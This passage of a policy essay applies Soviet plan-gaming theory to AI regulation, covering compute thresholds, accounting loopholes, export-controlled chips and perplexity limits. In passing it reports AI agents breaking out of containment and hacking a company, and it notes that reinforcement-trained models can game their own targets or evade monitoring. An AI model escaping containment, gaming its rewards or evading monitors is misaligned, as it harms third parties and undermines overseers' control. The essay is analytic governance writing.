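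Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. This too counts against the prediction. However, if regulators later set limits relative to each company's past figures, companies that had reported high figures would get looser limits. Companies would then want to exaggerate these measurements and could disclose them early to secure a high baseline. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but regulators who plan to use voluntary figures as a baseline should consider this incentive.

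The model also predicts that developers will hide capability in tests that inform the next threshold, most simply through under-elicitation. The incentive is still weak in the American states because no state law ties its threshold to test results. It could grow once California's Department of Technology begins its yearly reviews of the state's definitions, if the department relies on developers' own test results.

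The last prediction, based on the late plan revisions, is that developers who write their own limits will loosen them as their models come close to breaching them. They can do this without needing a ministry's agreement.

### Revisions of company safety frameworks

Several revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023, fit the prediction. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, the company narrowed the matching security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to halt training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

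The May 2025 change most resembles a late plan revision, because the requirement became easier just before Anthropic had to meet it. But in the same release, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. A company merely gaming its framework would have used that uncertainty to avoid the safeguards.

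It is hard to tell gaming from learning here. The early frameworks set requirements for models that did not yet exist, so some were bound to be wrong, and a company discovers which only as it approaches them. But if companies were only correcting mistakes, they should find about as many requirements that were too weak as too strict. The most important revisions to the pause commitments have loosened them. With so few companies and revisions, this pattern is at best suggestive of gaming.

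California law may strengthen the incentive. It lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but breaking the framework can lead to a fine. A developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements therefore has good reason to revise that requirement first. The revision must at least be made public, which was often not true of Soviet plan corrections.

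Anthropic's newest limits on itself are also mixed evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is about a quarter of the shortest one he recommends. A factory director who wrote his own plan would also have chosen a target that was easy to meet. The training delay looks more demanding, since it moves the start from November to January while competitors carry on.

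### Why Anthropic asked for a lower threshold

Anthropic's behaviour over the threshold is harder to explain. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 adds that many took far fewer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that this total includes training after pretraining, which the American state laws also count. These models are therefore below the threshold as the laws define it.

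Anthropic had already proposed a threshold lower than the state thresholds, which were missing some of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders generally assumed that those models had used more compute, so a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would have kept quiet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, recommends federal rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development. The duties would include independent evaluation, and the government could block dangerous models.

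The company's own explanation is that the risks have become serious enough for binding rules. Amodei writes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found serious weaknesses in widely used software. He now compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers.

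David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, sees a commercial motive. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times more compute than 10^25 FLOPs, so the rules would reach smaller developers, who are less able to afford them. In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

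A disclosure by Anthropic refuted part of this argument within a week. On 30 November, Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27 operations. Four days later, the disclosure showed that some frontier models had needed less than a tenth of that. A threshold of 10^26 would miss these models, while one of 10^25 would probably catch many of them. The disclosure therefore helped Anthropic's side of the dispute, which may be one reason the company made it.

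The size test also weakens Sacks's argument. A start-up with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. If anything, this gives small companies an advantage over Anthropic. The companies with the most reason to complain are those that meet the size test and whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because Anthropic's proposal would cover them and the state laws don't. Sacks's argument is stronger when he says "eventually", because AI companies are growing quickly and more of them would pass a fixed revenue figure each year.

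A lower threshold would probably cost Anthropic little. Its statement covered only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought its strongest ones had probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the company already has the main duties under California's law. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more of its models under the rules, but Anthropic would not need to build a compliance department from scratch. In the model's terms, c is close to zero for Anthropic, and it may even be negative if the rule costs competitors more.

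The duties above the threshold matter at least as much as where the threshold is set, and Anthropic's draft bill was more lenient on those duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by showing a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

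A low threshold with light duties can cost a company less than a high threshold with heavy ones. This is a serious problem for the simple model, which treats the threshold as the whole rule. Soviet directors had little say over what happened when a factory missed its plan, so they fought over the target. An AI company can lobby over the threshold, duties, exemptions and penalties together, and it can give ground on the most visible of these without losing much.

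Still, commercial advantage doesn't explain everything, because delaying its own training run by six weeks doesn't burden Anthropic's competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the delay is at least consistent with that. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period, so investors don't seem to have thought them very expensive.

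The largest companies also disagree about stricter rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. If such rules reliably protected rich companies from small rivals, Google and OpenAI should want them as much as Anthropic does.

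Anthropic was probably sincerely worried about the risks and also chose a form of regulation that it could easily live with. The ratchet effect would have predicted its behaviour better if a lower threshold would have imposed large new costs on it. A fairer test would be a company whose largest model took, say, 5 × 10^25 operations to train. That company has no duties under the state laws but would have many under a 10^25 threshold, so if it discovers how to match frontier models with that much compute, it has a strong reason to keep its training compute secret.

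## Stopping just below a compute threshold

A developer can avoid a rule triggered by a compute threshold without hiding anything. It can train its next model with slightly less compute than the threshold, or train the model it wanted and count the operations in a way that gives a smaller total. Both are tempting because its obligations change at the threshold.

A compute threshold is a notch, because the first operation past 10^26 triggers all the duties at once. The bonus for fulfilling a Soviet plan worked the same way. An income-tax band is more gradual, because a worker who earns one pound over the limit pays the higher rate only on that pound. Hardly anyone wants to finish just on the unfavourable side of a notch, so cases bunch on the favourable side and leave a gap on the other, as happened with English ambulance times at 8 minutes.

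False Soviet reports clustered at the target. Harrison examined 16 cases of fraud and found that the median claim was 100.9 percent of plan. Managers who were inventing output could as easily have claimed 110 percent, but that would have attracted attention and probably a higher plan the next year. The sample is small and includes only managers who were caught. If bolder liars were caught more often, the true clustering was even tighter. For a developer trying to stay under a ceiling of 10^26 operations, the equivalent is reporting a total of 0.99 × 10^26.

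### How far above the line the incentive reaches

Suppose a model trained with C operations is worth a·ln C to its developer, so that every doubling of compute adds the same value, and training costs p·C, where p is the price per operation. The developer should keep adding compute until one more operation is worth what it costs, which happens when a/C = p. The whole run then costs p·C = a, an amount we call S.

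Now suppose the ideal run would use x times the threshold, and the developer shrinks it to fit.

1. Compute falls by a factor of x, so the developer loses value of S ln x.
2. The cost of the run falls from S to S/x, which saves S − S/x.
3. The net loss is the difference, S(ln x − 1 + 1/x).

For a developer whose ideal run costs $100 million, the figures are:

| Ideal run, as a multiple of the threshold | Value lost ($ million) | Compute cost saved ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
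|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.23 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 40.5 | 33.3 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 109.9 | 66.7 | 43.2 |
| 10 | 230.3 | 90.0 | 140.3 |

The developer shrinks the run if the net loss from doing so is smaller than the cost of complying with the duties. If compliance costs $2 million, developers therefore shrink runs planned at up to about 23 percent above the threshold, and if it costs $20 million, they shrink those planned at up to about twice the threshold. They shrink a run planned at ten times the threshold only if compliance costs more than $140 million.

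Duties costing 2 percent of a run can shrink it by almost a fifth because a developer loses little by stopping slightly short of the ideal size, where the last operations are barely worth buying. For small overshoots, the loss from stopping at the threshold is roughly half of S times the square of the overshoot, so a developer whose ideal run is 10 percent over the threshold gives up only about half a percent of S.

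This also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion is self-defeating because it produces a weaker model. A developer who cuts a training run's compute by 19 percent avoids all the duties and gets a model that is only slightly weaker.

Developers too far over the threshold to gain from shrinking a run can still use creative counting. Suppose that for $1 million in legal and engineering work, a developer can move enough operations into categories that the law doesn't count. A developer up to about 16 percent over the line would still rather shrink the run, because that costs less than $1 million. One that is 50 percent over would lose $7.2 million by shrinking, so without creative counting it would pay the $2 million to comply. With creative counting, it trains the model at full size, reports a figure below the line and saves $1 million. How far over the line a developer can go this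 way depends only on how many operations the definition lets it leave out.

The model simplifies a good deal, most importantly by applying the compliance cost to each AI model, when the American laws put most of their duties on the developer. A company with one AI model above 10^26 already needs a safety framework, so its next such model adds little beyond another transparency report. The incentive to stay below the threshold should therefore be strongest for large companies approaching it for the first time. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue have few duties whether or not they cross it.

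The model also leaves out competition. If the best AI model wins most of the customers, the last tenth of a training run may be worth far more than a smooth logarithm implies. Developers who expect to add months of reinforcement learning, but are uncertain how much compute it will take, also need to leave room for it, so runs may bunch at 0.7 or 0.8 of the threshold instead of just below it. In California, shrinking a run partway through may not avoid the duties. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client note, they cover anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a developer has to plan a smaller run from the start.

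The compliance cost and the kind of company near the threshold will both change. In November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state ties those standards to 10^26 operations, companies will have more incentive to stay below that threshold. Cheaper chips will also bring it within reach of companies with smaller budgets. A company whose ideal run costs $25 million would shrink that run to avoid the same $2 million in compliance costs if it were up to about 53 percent above the threshold.

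### Choosing which operations to count

Developing a frontier model is a long project, and the law has to define which parts of it count as "training". The table shows an invented project whose total training compute depends heavily on that definition.

| Part of the project | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
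| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Discarded runs | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

The state laws clearly count the top two rows, which together leave this model just below the threshold. Adding any other row would put it above.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, notes that the EU counts the operations used to generate it but President Biden's executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data made up about 25 percent of the pre-training budget. A developer with the same proportion and a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would fall to 0.9 × 10^26 by leaving it out. The data for phi-4 came from OpenAI's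 GPT-4o, and a company that buys data from someone else's model may not know how many operations went into it.

Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI finds that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, leaving out the compute used to train the teacher and to produce the outputs the student imitates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. A company that trained its own teacher above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer in California, so distillation does little to help it avoid regulation there. It does help a company that distills someone else's model, and in Europe it could help any company, because the EU classifies each model separately. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier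 model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

Counting only part of a model's development can make its cost look small. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to train. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that V3 learned heavily from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, whose cost the figure left out. DeepSeek's report did say that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. No threshold depended on the figure, so this wasn't gaming in the sense used here, but a company with a legal reason to report a low number could use the same method.

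Discarded runs are harder to classify. Developers often train several versions of a model and release the best one, so the discarded versions helped produce the released model even though none of their operations went into it. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommended that developers leave discarded branches out of the compute count. It would also exclude recomputation, where chips repeat a calculation to save memory.

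Merging models creates a similar problem. Developers can average the weights of several related models to make one that is better than any of them. Suppose a company trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 operations, trains three copies of it further with 3 × 10^25 each, and merges the results. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but each copy took only 7 × 10^25, including the base model's training.

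Later fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold. If a developer releases a model at 0.95 × 10^26 and each monthly update adds 1 percent of the threshold, the sixth update takes it over. The state laws add such updates to the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold just by calling each update a new model. However, the developer still judges which changes are material enough to count.

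A company may also start from someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is another notch, and a company can stay below it by stopping at 32 percent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a second, lower threshold for further training of a model it already covered.

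### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues set out to close these loopholes without making the count impossible to carry out. They propose seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the project, including discarded runs, synthetic data and teacher models.
2. Leave out resources that others have released openly, such as a free base model.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images from the training data.
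4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Several of the proposal's rules close loopholes that its other rules would create. The exemption for open resources would let a developer release a half-finished base model, download it again and continue training with a compute count of zero. The proposal therefore suggests counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. It also treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they can't divide a training run between them. The safety exemption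 could lead developers to relabel ordinary training as safety work, so they would have to show in the itemised report that the work didn't also make the model more capable.

The separate cost threshold addresses substitution between people and machines. Models can write data for less money than people can, but they use a lot of compute, whereas people use none. A developer can therefore stay below a compute threshold by hiring writers, or below a cost threshold by generating the text, but staying below both is harder. No law now in force sets a threshold for development cost. The $500 million test in the American laws measures a company's revenue, which is weak evidence about any particular model.

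Counting the whole project can give equally capable models very different totals. If one developer had three failed runs along the way, its total would be much higher. The more the count includes, the more it measures a company's spending rather than the model. A developer also can't know in advance how many runs will fail, so it can't predict its total, and predictability was one of the main attractions of compute as a measure. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to several models.

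Developers could also game their estimates. If a regulator tolerated errors of 20 percent, a developer whose best estimate was 1.1 × 10^26 could report 0.9 × 10^26 and still be within the margin. The itemised report is probably the most valuable of the seven principles, since it would show whether a company's estimates tended to be too high or too low.

### Chips redesigned to meet export limits

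The best-documented bunching around an AI threshold involves hardware. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600.

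About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed in early 2023. Nvidia was open about the change and said the A800 met the government's test. The change was lawful and reduced only the feature that was easiest to give up.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rules |
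|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Exempt until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Exempt until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Exempt until April 2025 |

The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and it added a lower tier starting at 2,400. It also limited the score per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from getting round the rule with large numbers of small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score was just over 1 percent below the new 2,400 limit. In December 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut line, she would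 control it the very next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and three months later it told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

The second rule worked much better than the first. The H800, which the first rule allowed, kept all of the H100's processing score, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The H20 had only about 15 percent of that score, so Nvidia could get under the second rule's line only by making a chip that was much slower for training. The second rule didn't limit memory speed, though, and the H20 could read its own memory faster than an H100, which helps in running a finished model.

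Nvidia moved so quickly because China had been providing roughly a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue, and a chip above the line could be shut out of that whole market. In terms of the notch model, the penalty for crossing was very large, while for AI developers it is still small. The chip case is therefore better evidence of what would happen if legislators attached a ban or a long wait to 10^26 operations than of how AI developers behave now. Nvidia's response was also unusually easy to see, because it publishes its chips' specifications and anyone could compare them with the rule. AI developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their models.

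### Are developers already bunching below 10^26?

Anthropic reported for 2026 that most of its Claude models were below 10^26 operations, many of them well below. That so many were well below is evidence against gaming. A company trying to avoid the state laws would want its models below the threshold but close to it, because reducing compute further would make them worse without removing any more duties.

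In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov put Anthropic's strongest models above the compute threshold. He guesses that these are Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5, with Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below it. If he is right, Anthropic already has the main duties, so keeping a smaller model below the threshold would reduce its obligations very little.

Better training methods are a simpler explanation. Nesov estimates that the methods Anthropic began to use in 2026 cut the compute needed to reach a given model strength to about a third. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, so a model of the same strength would now take about 10^26. A developer could therefore finish a run right at the legal threshold without trying to avoid it.

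Efficiency doesn't fully explain the size of the runs, though. In the notch model, a threefold gain in efficiency adds the same amount to the value of every possible run, so the ideal size stays the same and the developer gets a better model. Something else must make a smaller run attractive, most likely the cost of serving customers. A company pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so it may prefer to use some of the gain to make the model smaller and cheaper to run.

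An undercount of compute would look much like high efficiency to outsiders. If a company leaves out a third of its operations, its model seems to achieve more per operation, so apparent efficiency doesn't prove that the company counted honestly.

Better data on the distribution of training runs would help detect gaming only if the incentive to game is strong. The projection is for about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027. As a simplification, assume that 30 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27. If compliance costs $2 million, gaming should leave a gap from the threshold to 23 percent above it. Without gaming, only one or two of the 30 models would normally fall in that range, and there is about a 25 percent chance that none would. If compliance costs $20 million, the gap should extend to about twice the threshold. That range would normally hold four or five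 models, and the chance of it being empty by luck is below 1 percent.

Outsiders' own estimates are too inaccurate for this comparison. Before the disclosure, Nesov had put the training of an Opus 4 model at about 3 × 10^26, which is at least three times too high if that model was below the threshold. That error is larger than either gap. The comparison requires figures from the companies, calculated on a common standard.

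Internal company records would be better evidence than the distribution of training runs. An auditor could compare the compute planned at the start of a run with the amount finally used, and ask why it changed. Chip-hours and electricity use would give a rough check on the total. The strongest evidence would be a change in accounting method as a run neared 10^26, for instance if a company had always counted the compute used to generate synthetic data and then stopped. A new law would offer another test. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 and runs then began to cluster just below it, where they had not clustered before, efficiency would be an unlikely explanation.

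A threshold can also miss what it was meant to catch when nobody games it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That threshold is based on harm rather than compute, but legislators also had to choose a number before they knew what they needed to catch.

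### How many models will cross each line

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They give each range a 90 percent chance of containing the true number. They also expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to grow each year.

These forecasts, published in April 2025, extend earlier trends in compute, and the Claude figures suggest that the count above 10^26 could come out low. A low count wouldn't show that developers were avoiding the threshold. The upper end of the forecast range is more than three times the lower end, so ten models could stop just short of 10^26 without making the total look unusual.

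A relative threshold would capture a steadier number of models each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Rivals would also find it hard to stop just below the threshold, because they would need to know how much compute the leader had used. If the leader's largest run took 8 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 8 × 10^25. But honest developers who didn't know the leader's figure would be unsure whether the rule applied to them, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold. Developers could then aim just below it until the next update.

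## Meeting the number at the expense of what is not measured

Any single number leaves something out, and an organisation that has to meet the number can do so by taking time, money and care away from whatever is not measured, which then gets worse. This is called quality-for-quantity substitution. For example, an English eye hospital cancelled follow-up appointments to meet its target for new patients.

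Auditors find this harder to catch than a lie. They can check for invented output by looking for the missing goods. If the goods are real but shoddy, the count is correct, and auditors have to ask about quality, which nobody had to record.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of the problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some better than others. If effort on one task leaves less for the rest, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

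Suppose a building director has 100 workers. If he assigns m of them to erect flats, they complete 10√m flats. The other 100 − m work on floors, plaster and plumbing, and raise the quality of the interiors to 10√(100 − m) points out of 100. Because of the square roots, each extra worker on a job adds less than the one before. The planner pays a bonus of b rubles per flat and nothing for quality, but the director values each point of quality at one ruble because tenants complain.

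He does best when he can't gain by moving another worker in either direction. That happens when b/√m = 1/√(100 − m), which simplifies to m/(100 − m) = b². The last column of the table gives the equivalent number of perfect flats, which is the number of flats multiplied by their quality.

| Bonus per flat (rubles) | Workers erecting flats | Workers on interiors | Flats reported | Quality (out of 100) | Worth in perfect flats |
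|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 32 | 30 |

Tripling the bonus raises reported output by 34 percent and makes the housing worth 40 percent less. A planner who saw only the reports would think the higher bonus had worked and might raise it again.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it. That may be one reason so many employers pay fixed salaries. An employer can also try to measure the neglected task, or give the two tasks to different people so that nobody can neglect one for the other. The problem goes away if effort on one task makes the other easier.

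A ceiling has the opposite effect on effort. If a rule limits one way of making an AI model more capable, developers have a reason to put more effort into the other ways.

### Flats without roofs and the giant nail

Harrison gives a Soviet case much worse than the one in the bottom row of the table. During a housing drive in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished in the last days of 1960. The blocks had no floors, plastering or water, and some had no roofs. The date explains much of this, because a block accepted on 30 December counted in full towards the 1960 plan but would have added nothing to it if the builders had taken until February to finish it properly.

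Putting up real buildings but skipping the work that would have made them habitable was substitution. Accepting the blocks as finished was false reporting by the officials. Substitution often leads to false reporting, because once quality falls far enough, someone has to lie about it for the work to be accepted.

The best-known story about Soviet planning is about a nail factory. In the usual version, planners set a target for the number of nails, and the factory made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to a target by weight, it made a single gigantic nail. The story goes back to a cartoon in *Krokodil*, the official Soviet satirical magazine, in which the director points to an enormous nail hanging in a workshop as fulfilment of the month's plan. Alec Nove described the cartoon in his work on the Soviet economy, which probably helped spread the story in the West. The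 tiny nails seem to be a later addition.

So the story is satire, and nobody appears to have found a factory that made such a nail. But the cartoonist was exaggerating a practice that readers knew. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners counted their output in tons. In another real example, factories would not replace the chemical industry's cast-iron pipes with lighter plastic ones.

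The single giant nail in the cartoon would have got the director into trouble at once, but a chandelier that weighed twice as much as it should would still light a room. An AI company that games a safety quota will probably act like the chandelier makers, doing work that looks reasonable but is somewhat less useful than it should be.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's proposal for common limits on AI development relies mainly on pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely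 tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage of the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

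Loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, so a loss limit would catch improvements that a training compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply that makes this point, from a commenter at METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models, which the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one.

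Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the figures, with each model's overall ability scored on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
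| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on an index of capability. OpenAI trained o1, largely by reinforcement learning, to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year on its own, similar index since reasoning models appeared. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is therefore more than a year of progress, and a limit on loss would not have detected any of it.

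A loss limit could also have stopped the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that period through training done after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a minimum pretraining loss slightly below GPT-4's, it would hardly have affected OpenAI until 2026, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

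Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is the multitask model applied to a ceiling, with effort moving from the limited task to another. The shift matters because a model rewarded for results can learn to game its own targets by getting the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Pretraining is also easier for outsiders to follow. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can track large runs through the chips and energy they need.

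Anthropic has a stake in this argument. Davidmanheim points out that the company's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so they would reach a crude limit first. But the figures for GPT-4o and o1 don't depend on that difference, since both are OpenAI models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape a limit. He fitted an equation to data on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its perplexity after pretraining. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent.

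If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less. Ivanov's models come from a period without a limit, when developers could freely divide their effort between pretraining and later stages. Under a limit, they would move researchers and chips to the later stages, and the figure of 6.9 points a year would rise. If it reached 10, the limit would slow progress by only a quarter. Ivanov doubts that his estimate would hold once a limit had made later training one of the few ways left to improve a model.

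Developers could also raise the measured loss without making the model much worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it can otherwise be as capable as its developer wants. More plausibly, a developer could leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining and add them later. A test of the pretrained model would then show a weakness that the finished model doesn't have.

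A developer could also keep a model's loss per token above the limit by splitting text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 9 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. Regulators can prevent this fairly easily by measuring loss per character, and Ivanov adjusted his figures for differences of this kind.

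Davidmanheim argues that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although it would be trivial to sabotage on a known set of data. He agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Ivanov adds that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and may be the right amount. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include a measure of reinforcement learning.

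Kaplan also wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is essentially Holmström and Milgrom's advice to measure the neglected task. It would help only if the extra measures had limits too. Otherwise developers would shift their effort in the same direction as before, though the public could see the shift more clearly.

### Shares of compute and safety spending

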